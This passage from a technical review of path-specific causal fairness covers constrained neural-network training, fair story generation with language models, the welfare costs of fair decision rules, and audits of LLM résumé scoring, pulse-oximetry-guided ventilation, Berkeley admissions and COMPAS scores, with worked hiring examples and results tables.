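For an attribute such as age, Edström and colleagues require a slope of zero along forbidden routes and the real slope along permitted ones, as described earlier. They prove that these two requirements are sometimes incompatible. Suppose the direct arrow from age to the outcome is forbidden and the arrow from experience to the outcome is permitted. Then a predictor can meet both requirements if and only if age and experience do not interact, meaning that an extra year of experience has the same effect on the outcome at every age.

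The same problem arises in the hiring example, where the attribute has only two values. A licence raises a man's chance of being hired by 30 percentage points and a woman's by 20, so no predictor that ignores sex can reproduce both effects. If the employer hired 40% of women with a licence, the effect would be 30 points for everyone, and a predictor of 0.45 with a licence and 0.15 without one would meet both demands. Fitting a predictor to the licence alone would give 0.46 and 0.14, which overstates the effect by 2 points.

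To build such a predictor, Edström and colleagues first train a neural network without constraints and then continue training it with a new loss. The loss has three parts:

1. How far the predictions have moved from those of the original network.
2. The size of the slopes along forbidden arrows.
3. The difference between the new and original slopes along permitted arrows.

The developer chooses the weights on the second and third parts. In simulations without interaction, increasing both weights improved the slopes along both kinds of arrow. In simulations where the outcome was a product of three inputs, stronger constraints reduced the forbidden slope but did not bring the permitted slopes closer to their true values.

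When Edström and colleagues penalised only the forbidden slope in the simulation without interaction, part of the protected attribute's influence shifted to correlated inputs, as it did in the hiring model when the firm left out sex. The third part, which penalises changes in the permitted slopes, limited this shift but made the network somewhat less accurate.

### Removing effects from language-model output

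A language model can generate several related attributes at once, and each may affect the next. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment-support service. She asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes the woman's education, employment status and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but allow effects that pass through education.

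Their method leaves the language model's weights alone and works in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the attributes that the request supplies and those that it asks for.
2. The system estimates how these attributes are distributed in a real population, using survey data.
3. It obtains a causal graph, either from a stored collection or from a second language model.
4. The user chooses whether to remove direct, indirect and spurious effects, and which variables are business necessities. The system then adjusts the population data to match.
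5. It draws the requested values from the adjusted data and puts them into the prompt. The language model writes a story around them, and the system checks that the story states them correctly.

The adjustment in the fourth step uses fairadapt, which corrects features one at a time in causal order and preserves ranks. For example, a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile for women like her would get the salary at the 70th percentile for comparable men. The method also relies on the assumption that ranks are preserved when the business-necessity set is not backward closed and the data alone do not determine the permitted effects.

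Users can also make requests that run against the causal order, such as supplying a person's age, education, employment and salary and asking the model to fill in the sex. The system first adjusts the population, then looks up which sexes go with those values in the adjusted population. If the user has removed all the effects of sex on the other attributes, salary no longer provides information about sex, and the answer depends only on age.

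Okanović and colleagues tested the system with four language models, three American surveys and one simulated population. The table gives the average size, in percentage points, of each effect in the reference population and in the generated stories. "Earlier attributes" are outcomes, such as income, that can affect a final attribute, such as marijuana use.

| Effects the user removes | Effect measured | Earlier attributes | Final attributes |
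|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 5.59 → 0.75 | 6.82 → 1.32 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 3.33 → 1.04 | 2.62 → 0.97 |
| Spurious | Spurious | 0.76 → 0.09 | 2.98 → 0.08 |
| All three | Whole gap between groups | 8.65 → 0.64 | 6.56 → 0.54 |

The chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the other seven, the population effect was already below 0.8 points. When the user removed all three effects, each was small, so the low totals did not come from large effects cancelling out.

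These reductions are relative to the survey population, not to what the language models would have written unaided. The language models do not choose the attributes, which explains why all four gave such similar results. The figures mainly show that the system can adjust a dataset and that language models can faithfully describe the records it draws. Another language model read the attributes back from a sample of the stories, and its readings matched the drawn values at least 98.7% of the time. The system controls only these attributes, so a story's wording can still contain stereotypes.

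The results are less clear when the user permits some routes. In the simulated population, Okanović and colleagues permitted every route from sex to salary through education and removed all other effects. The gap in the share of people on low salaries fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points. When they removed only the indirect effects that bypass education, the total indirect effect rose slightly, from 6.96 to 7.26 points. They attribute what remained to the permitted routes, but their measurements do not separate those routes from the forbidden one through employment.

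The system also needs representative population data and a credible graph. If a language model generates the wrong graph, the system will remove the wrong effects.

### The cost of fair decision rules

A decision-maker usually cares about a policy's results as well as how it treats each applicant. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying path-specific criteria are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another available policy that every stakeholder would prefer.

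The hiring example shows how this can happen. Suppose that both routes from sex to hiring are forbidden, that the firm sees only sex and the licence, and that each person's chance of being hired must be the same as it would have been had they been the other sex. In the structural equations used so far, each person has a single random number that determines both whether they would have a licence as a man and whether they would have one as a woman.

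- A woman with a licence would also have one as a man, so licensed women and licensed men must have the same chance of a job.
- One in three men with a licence would not have one as a woman. A licensed man's chance must therefore equal two thirds of a licensed woman's plus one third of an unlicensed woman's. Since the licensed woman's chance equals his, the unlicensed woman's must too.
- A man without a licence would also lack one as a woman, so his chance must be the same again.

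The only fair policy is a lottery. Suppose the firm has 50 jobs and 100 applicants, half of them women, and that 80% of people with a licence and 50% of people without one would do the job well. A lottery would, on average, hire 25 women and yield 32.5 good workers. If the firm instead hired all 20 women with a licence, 10 women without one and 20 men with one, it would have 30 women and an average of 37 good workers. Anyone who values good workers and doesn't object to hiring more women would prefer the second policy.

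Nilforoshan and colleagues use college admissions as their main example. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [belongs to the target group].

Stakeholders can disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, but it cannot be negative. More generally, the theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. The college can admit only a limited share of applicants.

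Under these assumptions, every undominated policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the full proof for a related criterion and use the same argument for path-specific fairness. Requiring fairness among one kind of applicant determines how the groups' cut-offs relate to each other, and the limit on places then determines their values. Fairness among a second kind of applicant would therefore hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants would break it.

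This argument requires at least two kinds of applicant, so the theorem does not cover a criterion that compares only averages over the whole population. The argument also requires applicants' values to vary continuously. If the licence route is permitted in the hiring example, the firm can fill its 50 jobs with the 50 licence holders and get 40 good workers, which is the maximum possible. That policy depends only on the licence and is not dominated.

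The result is harsher when the criterion compares people who share every feature the college sees. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college saw only race and a test score, and the forbidden route ran from race through educational opportunities to the score. The best fair policy admitted everyone with the same probability. The criterion requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal an average of the chances attached to the scores she might have had in the other group. For applicants with the highest chance, this is possible only if all of those scores carry the same highest chance. If any score could have become any other, everyone must therefore have the same chance.

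When Nilforoshan and colleagues add a feature that race does not affect, such as age, the fair policy may use age but still not the score. The college could then admit people by age alone. It could use the score only if changing race would shift everybody's score by the same number of points, because it could then set cut-offs that differ by exactly that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects rare.

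Defenders of path criteria can reply that the conclusion depends on a disputed measure of welfare. The stakeholders in the theorem care about how many students graduate and how diverse they are, but not about why a particular applicant was rejected. The theorem does not cover the preferences of someone who believes that rejecting a person because of a forbidden route wrongs that person. "Every stakeholder" does not include every applicant either. Under the policy that beats the lottery in the hiring example, a man without a licence goes from an even chance of a job to none. That policy also favours some unlicensed women over licensed men, which an employer could hardly defend under Title VII.

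The influence that the criterion forbids may also affect the measure of success. If poor schooling lowers an applicant's chance of graduating, a college that maximises graduations will count that schooling against her. Similarly, in Silva's example of the business owner with prejudiced customers, a bank that counts only repaid loans treats the effect of their prejudice as a fact about the borrower.

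This reply justifies accepting some loss in results, but it is a much weaker defence of lotteries. In the admissions simulation, the lottery produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer people from the disadvantaged group than other available policies. Its defenders must explain to that group why fairness to them should mean fewer places. The problem comes mostly from forbidding paths through qualifications while comparing people feature by feature. A firm that forbids only its own direct response to sex can still choose the applicants who will do the job best, provided that sex doesn't help predict performance once the firm has seen their qualifications.

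## Measuring discrimination by route in existing systems

An auditor examining someone else's hiring system has to use its decisions and some records of the applicants to estimate how much of a gap between groups came through each route. She usually can't retrain the system or read its formula. She uses the same estimation formulas as a developer would, but other people chose which variables to record and who would appear in the data.

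### Résumés that resemble the workforce

Name-swapping audits give both applicants in a pair the same qualifications, so they cannot measure the route from sex or race through qualifications. *PopResume*, from March 2026, uses invented applicants whose sex, race, education and experience are correlated roughly as they are among American workers. It contains 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

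Each applicant starts as a record from a 2023 census survey of people aged 18 to 44 who work in the occupation. The record supplies sex, race, age, state and education. A model fitted to a long-running household survey adds years of experience. First names come from Social Security records for the applicant's sex and age, and surnames from census counts for their race. Fixed rules then turn the profile into a résumé with fictional schools.

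Four language models received the résumés as text. Four vision-language models received them as images, with and without a synthetic photograph of the applicant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was in both groups, so the audit covers seven models, all released before 2026. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description.

The audit sorts the mediators into qualifications (education and experience) and demographic proxies (name and state of residence). It treats effects through qualifications as business necessity and effects through proxies as redlining. In its formulas, proxies can affect qualifications but not the reverse, and a route that passes through both counts as a proxy route. A route's first arrow therefore determines whether it is permitted, so there is no recanting witness.

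The size of each part still depends on which one the analyst changes first. Suppose that a model treats everyone as a man and gives these average scores:

| | Women's proxies | Men's proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 60 | 63 |
| Men's qualifications | 64 | 70 |

Changing the qualifications first attributes 4 of the 10 points to them and 6 to the proxies. Changing the proxies first attributes 3 points to them and 7 to the qualifications. *PopResume* averages the two orders on the grounds that variables that may influence each other have no unique order. The qualifications then account for 5.5 points and the proxies for 4.5.

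Averaging splits the 3 points of interaction equally between a permitted and a forbidden route. Someone who thinks a name should never change what a qualification is worth would count all 3 as forbidden and attribute 6 points to the proxies.

### Five patterns

The audit has 120 cases, which combine five occupations, two protected attributes, three résumé formats and four models for each format. *PopResume* describes five patterns in these cases and counts an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The examples below all concern sex, and positive numbers mean the effect favours men.

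| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state sex or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Only qualifications matter | 6 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, teachers | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
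| Only proxies matter | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with photographs, nurses | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Both qualifications and proxies matter | 53 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, software developers | 1.19 | −0.11 | −1.46 | 2.76 |

A case can fit more than one pattern or none. In the second example, GPT-4o-mini gives male and female software developers almost the same average score because men's qualifications add about 1.6 points and the other routes subtract about as much. An audit of average scores would miss both effects.

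The 49 direct effects are hard to accept as direct, because a model that reads only a résumé can respond to sex only through something on the page. *PopResume* attributes these effects to the model inferring sex from entries such as the name, but an effect that runs through the name should be counted as an effect through a proxy.

It probably ends up in the direct effect because of how the analysis groups names. A first name counts as typically male or female if more than 75% of the people who have it are of that sex, and otherwise as neutral. Names in the same group can still differ in how strongly they suggest a person's sex, and the analysis attributes the effect of that difference to the direct route. The estimates also depend heavily on the few men with typically female names and the few women with typically male ones. This might be why Gemini's direct and proxy effects for accountants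 are so large and have opposite signs. Their sum, −0.96, is a more credible estimate of the effect of everything other than qualifications.

The counts also include very small effects, such as a direct effect of race of 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. If no direct effects existed, about four of the 80 tests would still find one by chance.

The résumés give the models little information about race. First names in this dataset depend only on sex and age, so the distinctively Black first names that earlier audits relied on are no more common among Black applicants than among others. Only the surname and the state can suggest race, and a state is far larger than the neighbourhoods that lenders redlined.

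The direct effect is easier to interpret when a photograph is included, because the photograph reveals sex and is not one of the listed mediators. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was for construction labourers, where InternVL2-8B's direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points.

### Oxygen readings in intensive care

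A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin and tends to read too high for dark-skinned patients. A doctor who trusts it may miss a dangerous shortage that a blood sample would reveal. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this error affects the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

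In their graph, A is race, V is the set of oxygen measurements, W is the other measurements made after admission, and Y is the treatment. The other measurements may affect V. The effect of interest is

E[Y(1, W(1), V(1, W(1)))] − E[Y(1, W(1), V(0, W(1)))],

where 1 stands for Black and 0 for white. Only the value on A→V changes, so this is an edge intervention. It compares Black patients' treatment with the treatment they would have received if their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients in otherwise the same condition. The analysis adjusts for age, sex and illness before admission.

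| Data | Admissions | Effect on the share ventilated | Effect on the length of ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, hospitals across the United States | 37,222 | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 4,897 | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

All four 95% intervals exclude zero. The oxygen route makes very little difference to whether Black patients receive ventilation, but they stay on it longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may use other information when deciding whether to start ventilation. They repeated the analysis without W, as some earlier research had done. Omitting W could exaggerate the disparity in ventilation rates or reverse its direction.

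V contains the oximeter reading, the oxygen level from the blood sample and the difference between them. If Black and white patients with the same W differ in their true oxygen levels, the measured effect includes treatment decisions that correctly reflect that difference, as well as the effect of the faulty device. V is therefore a single node that combines permitted and forbidden content, like the strength test at the construction agency.

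Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect is not identified if W and V have a hidden common cause. The severity of a patient's lung disease could easily be such a cause. W and V would then belong to the same district, and the arrows A→W and A→V would carry different values of A into it.

### Berkeley with a hidden common cause

Most causal analyses of the Berkeley admissions data assume that no hidden factor affects both an applicant's choice of department and the admission decision. If that assumption holds, an auditor can test for a direct effect of sex by comparing men and women within each department. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the assumption in an exchange with Bickel, noting that an applicant's state of residence, for example, might affect both. Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such a hidden common cause.

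Suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission. Then no one could be admitted to a department as a man but rejected by the same department as a woman. The people who would apply there and get in as men therefore cannot overlap with those who would apply there and be turned down as women. If nothing confounds sex, it follows that for every department m

P(M = m, Y = 1 | A = 0) + P(M = m, Y = 0 | A = 1) ≤ 1,

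where M is the department, Y is admission, and A is 0 for men and 1 for women. The same holds with the sexes exchanged. A violation would show that sex had a direct effect, given the other assumptions.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million distributions that were plausible given the data, and none violated the inequalities. They concluded that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable", because models with and without a direct effect could both have produced these data.

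The test had almost no chance of finding discrimination here. The sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the applicants of one sex apply to the same department, and none of the six departments drew a third of either sex. The same paper gives a range for the controlled direct effect of sex in each department. The width of the range is 2 minus the sum of the share of men and the share of women who applied there. At Berkeley, every range is therefore at least 1.3 wide, when the widest possible range, from −1 to 1, is 2.

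The ranges are wide in the hiring example too. If a hidden variable might affect both the licence and the decision, the direct effect of being a woman with a licence could be anything from −0.58 to +0.42. Without a hidden variable, it is −0.20.

### When the graph is in doubt

An auditor without a trusted graph can ask an expert to draw one or use an algorithm that infers arrows from patterns in the data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using records of 299 heart-failure patients. The protected attribute was sex and the outcome was death, so the study concerns a health disparity rather than anyone's decision.

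Their expert's graph linked 27 pairs of variables. The four algorithms recovered few of these links:

| Algorithm | Expert's links found | Other links added |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

Nagesh and colleagues calculated the effects of sex for only two graphs, the expert's and the one from FCI. The direct effect was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively. These changes of sign are weak evidence, because both effects had standard deviations above 39% with the expert's graph.

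The change in which variables counted as mediators is more informative. Ejection fraction, which measures how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs. Every other mediator in the expert's graph contributed to the spurious effect in FCI's graph. An auditor who forbids indirect effects but permits spurious ones could therefore reach different verdicts from the two graphs. The expert's graph isn't a secure standard either, because it is based on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which the usual definitions of these effects don't allow.

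Estimates for the COMPAS scores from Broward County disagree in a similar way. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that being Black directly multiplied a defendant's odds of being predicted to reoffend by 2.1. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* analysed scores from the same county with FCI and some background knowledge, and found a graph with no directed path from race to the score. Under that graph, the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction, so the whole gap of 25 percentage points in high scores is spurious.

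The paper gives a defendant's postcode as an example of a hidden variable behind the spurious effect. But race can affect where a person lives, and a postcode cannot cause someone's race. In a graph with an arrow from race to postcode, the postcode is a mediator and its share of the 25 points is an effect of race. The paper argues that the spurious effect should count as unfair here, since an algorithm could use it to infer where someone lives.

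### Selection into the data

A correct causal graph of the whole population can still give wrong answers about the people selected into a dataset. The usual kind of model assumes independent noise and an unconfounded protected attribute. Fawkes and colleagues showed that such a model can give the right counterfactuals after selection only if each person's chance of being selected, relative to the average for their sex, would be the same had they been of the other sex.

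In the earlier example where half of the women without a licence never applied, 70% of women and 100% of men applied. A woman without a licence therefore had a relative chance of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, whereas as a man she would have had a relative chance of 1. The condition fails, and it affects the two routes very differently:

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies | −0.16 | −0.04 |
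| Half of the women without a licence do not apply | −0.16 | −0.006 |

The effect through the licence almost disappears because the women it would have harmed are no longer in the data. The direct effect remains because the employer still treats each kind of applicant as before and men are still the baseline.

The direct effect can also change if selection depends on something the employer notices. Suppose the employer would hire 20% of the more confident half of women without a licence and none of the others, and only the more confident half apply. The recorded hiring rate for women without a licence is then 20%, the same as for men. The measured direct effect shrinks from −0.16 to −0.12, although the employer's rule has not changed.

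Fawkes and colleagues argue that even if the independence assumptions hold in the whole population, they are unlikely to hold after this kind of selection, because that would require an exact balance. They apply this objection to path-specific criteria as well as counterfactual fairness, since Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa, rely on the same assumptions to compute path-specific effects.

The objection applies to several of the audits above. The invented applicants in *PopResume* represent people who already work in each occupation, and sex strongly affects who becomes a construction labourer. The women in that job may differ from the men because of how they came to do it, so a difference in their qualifications isn't necessarily an effect of sex. The oximetry study includes only patients who had a blood sample taken within five minutes of an oximeter reading, and race might affect which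 patients are included. In the Berkeley case, Bhadane and colleagues point out that allowing for selection would only add possible explanations, so their verdict would still be "undecidable".

### Changing the model or changing the question

A route's effect may be impossible to compute even with the right graph and no selection. In such cases, Zhang, Wu and Wu removed routes from the model. Nabi and Shpitser called this "redefining success". The earlier example of two training courses shows how badly removing routes can go wrong.

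In this example, the firm flags an application if the reference letter names a different course from the one the applicant took. Suppose an auditor forbids the route from sex through the course to the firm but permits the one that also passes through the letter. The data are consistent with the forbidden route having an effect of zero, which would be true if sex does not influence the choice of course, and with an effect of 80 percentage points, which would be true if everyone would have switched courses had they been of the other sex.

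Removing the arrow from the course to the letter seems to solve the auditor's problem, but the altered model doesn't match the firm's records. In that model the letter is no better than a coin toss, so the model flags half of all applications for both sexes and the effect is exactly zero. The real firm flags 10% of applications.

Zhang, Wu and Wu's approach can be defended on practical grounds, since an auditor often has to report some number and removing a weak arrow may change little. She can partly check whether it does by comparing the altered model with the records. In this case, that comparison would rule out removing the arrow.

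Nabi and Shpitser's first alternative is to measure the missing variables. At Berkeley, that could mean recording each applicant's state of residence. When there is a recanting witness, a new variable helps if it shows how the witness responds to the protected attribute. If the auditor in the training example could record the coin toss behind each person's choice, she could see whether men and women with the same toss result took the same course.

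The auditor can also judge a wider set of routes together, but this works only if they all push the decision in the same direction. The two routes through the training course push in opposite directions. If everyone would have switched courses, one route adds 80 percentage points to the share of flagged applications and the other subtracts 80, so the effects cancel and the firm passes. The auditor usually has to argue from her knowledge of the system that the routes push in the same direction, because checking this in the data would require the separate effects, which she can't compute.

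The remaining option is to report every value that the data allow. For the training courses, the effect of the forbidden route lies between 0 and 80 points. This range is wide because half of the men and half of the women take each course, so everybody might have switched. If 95% of both men and women took the same course, at most 10% of people could have switched, and the range would be 0 to 8 points.

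### How wide the bounds are

The *Partial Identification* paper, from October 2025, calculates such ranges for the COMPAS scores. It samples thousands of causal models that fit both the graph and the records, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results. The table shows how many percentage points each part contributes to the gap in the share of people scoring above 5 out of 10.

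| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men and women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The zeros come from missing paths in the graph. Where the graph allows more than one part to be nonzero, the intervals are usually wide. The direct effect of age could be anywhere from 3 to 45 points, and the interval for the spurious part of age's effect is almost 58 points wide.

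Even these intervals are narrower than the full range of possible answers, because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models. They also depend on how the method samples models. More data would not remove that dependence, since many different models can fit the same records perfectly.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, published in September, calculate bounds on a different quantity: the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off along each route. The direct share is

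P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0))),

where a lower Y is worse. The data do not determine this share even without a recanting witness, because it depends on two responses of the same person. The bounds consider every way in which those responses could go together.

They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The mediator was neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome was adult mental health.

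| Route | Estimated share harmed | With sampling uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

The lower bound on direct harm is striking because the vouchers improved adult mental health on average. Harm here includes any worsening, however slight, and the bound assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. The indirect bounds rule out almost nothing, and a larger sample would not necessarily narrow them. In a simulation where Yan and colleagues knew the exact distributions, the indirect share was 22%, but the tightest possible bounds were still 18% and 80%.

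A lower bound could be useful to someone bringing a discrimination claim. For the employer with opposite preferences, whose average direct effect is zero, the overall hiring rates are consistent with no man losing a job if men were treated as women. Yan and colleagues tighten their bounds by comparing people with the same background, and comparing men with the same licence status works similarly here. Among men with a licence, the hiring rate would fall from 50% to 30%, so at least 20% of them would lose a job. Since 60% of men have a licence, at least 12 in every hundred men would lose a job if the employer treated them as it treats women.
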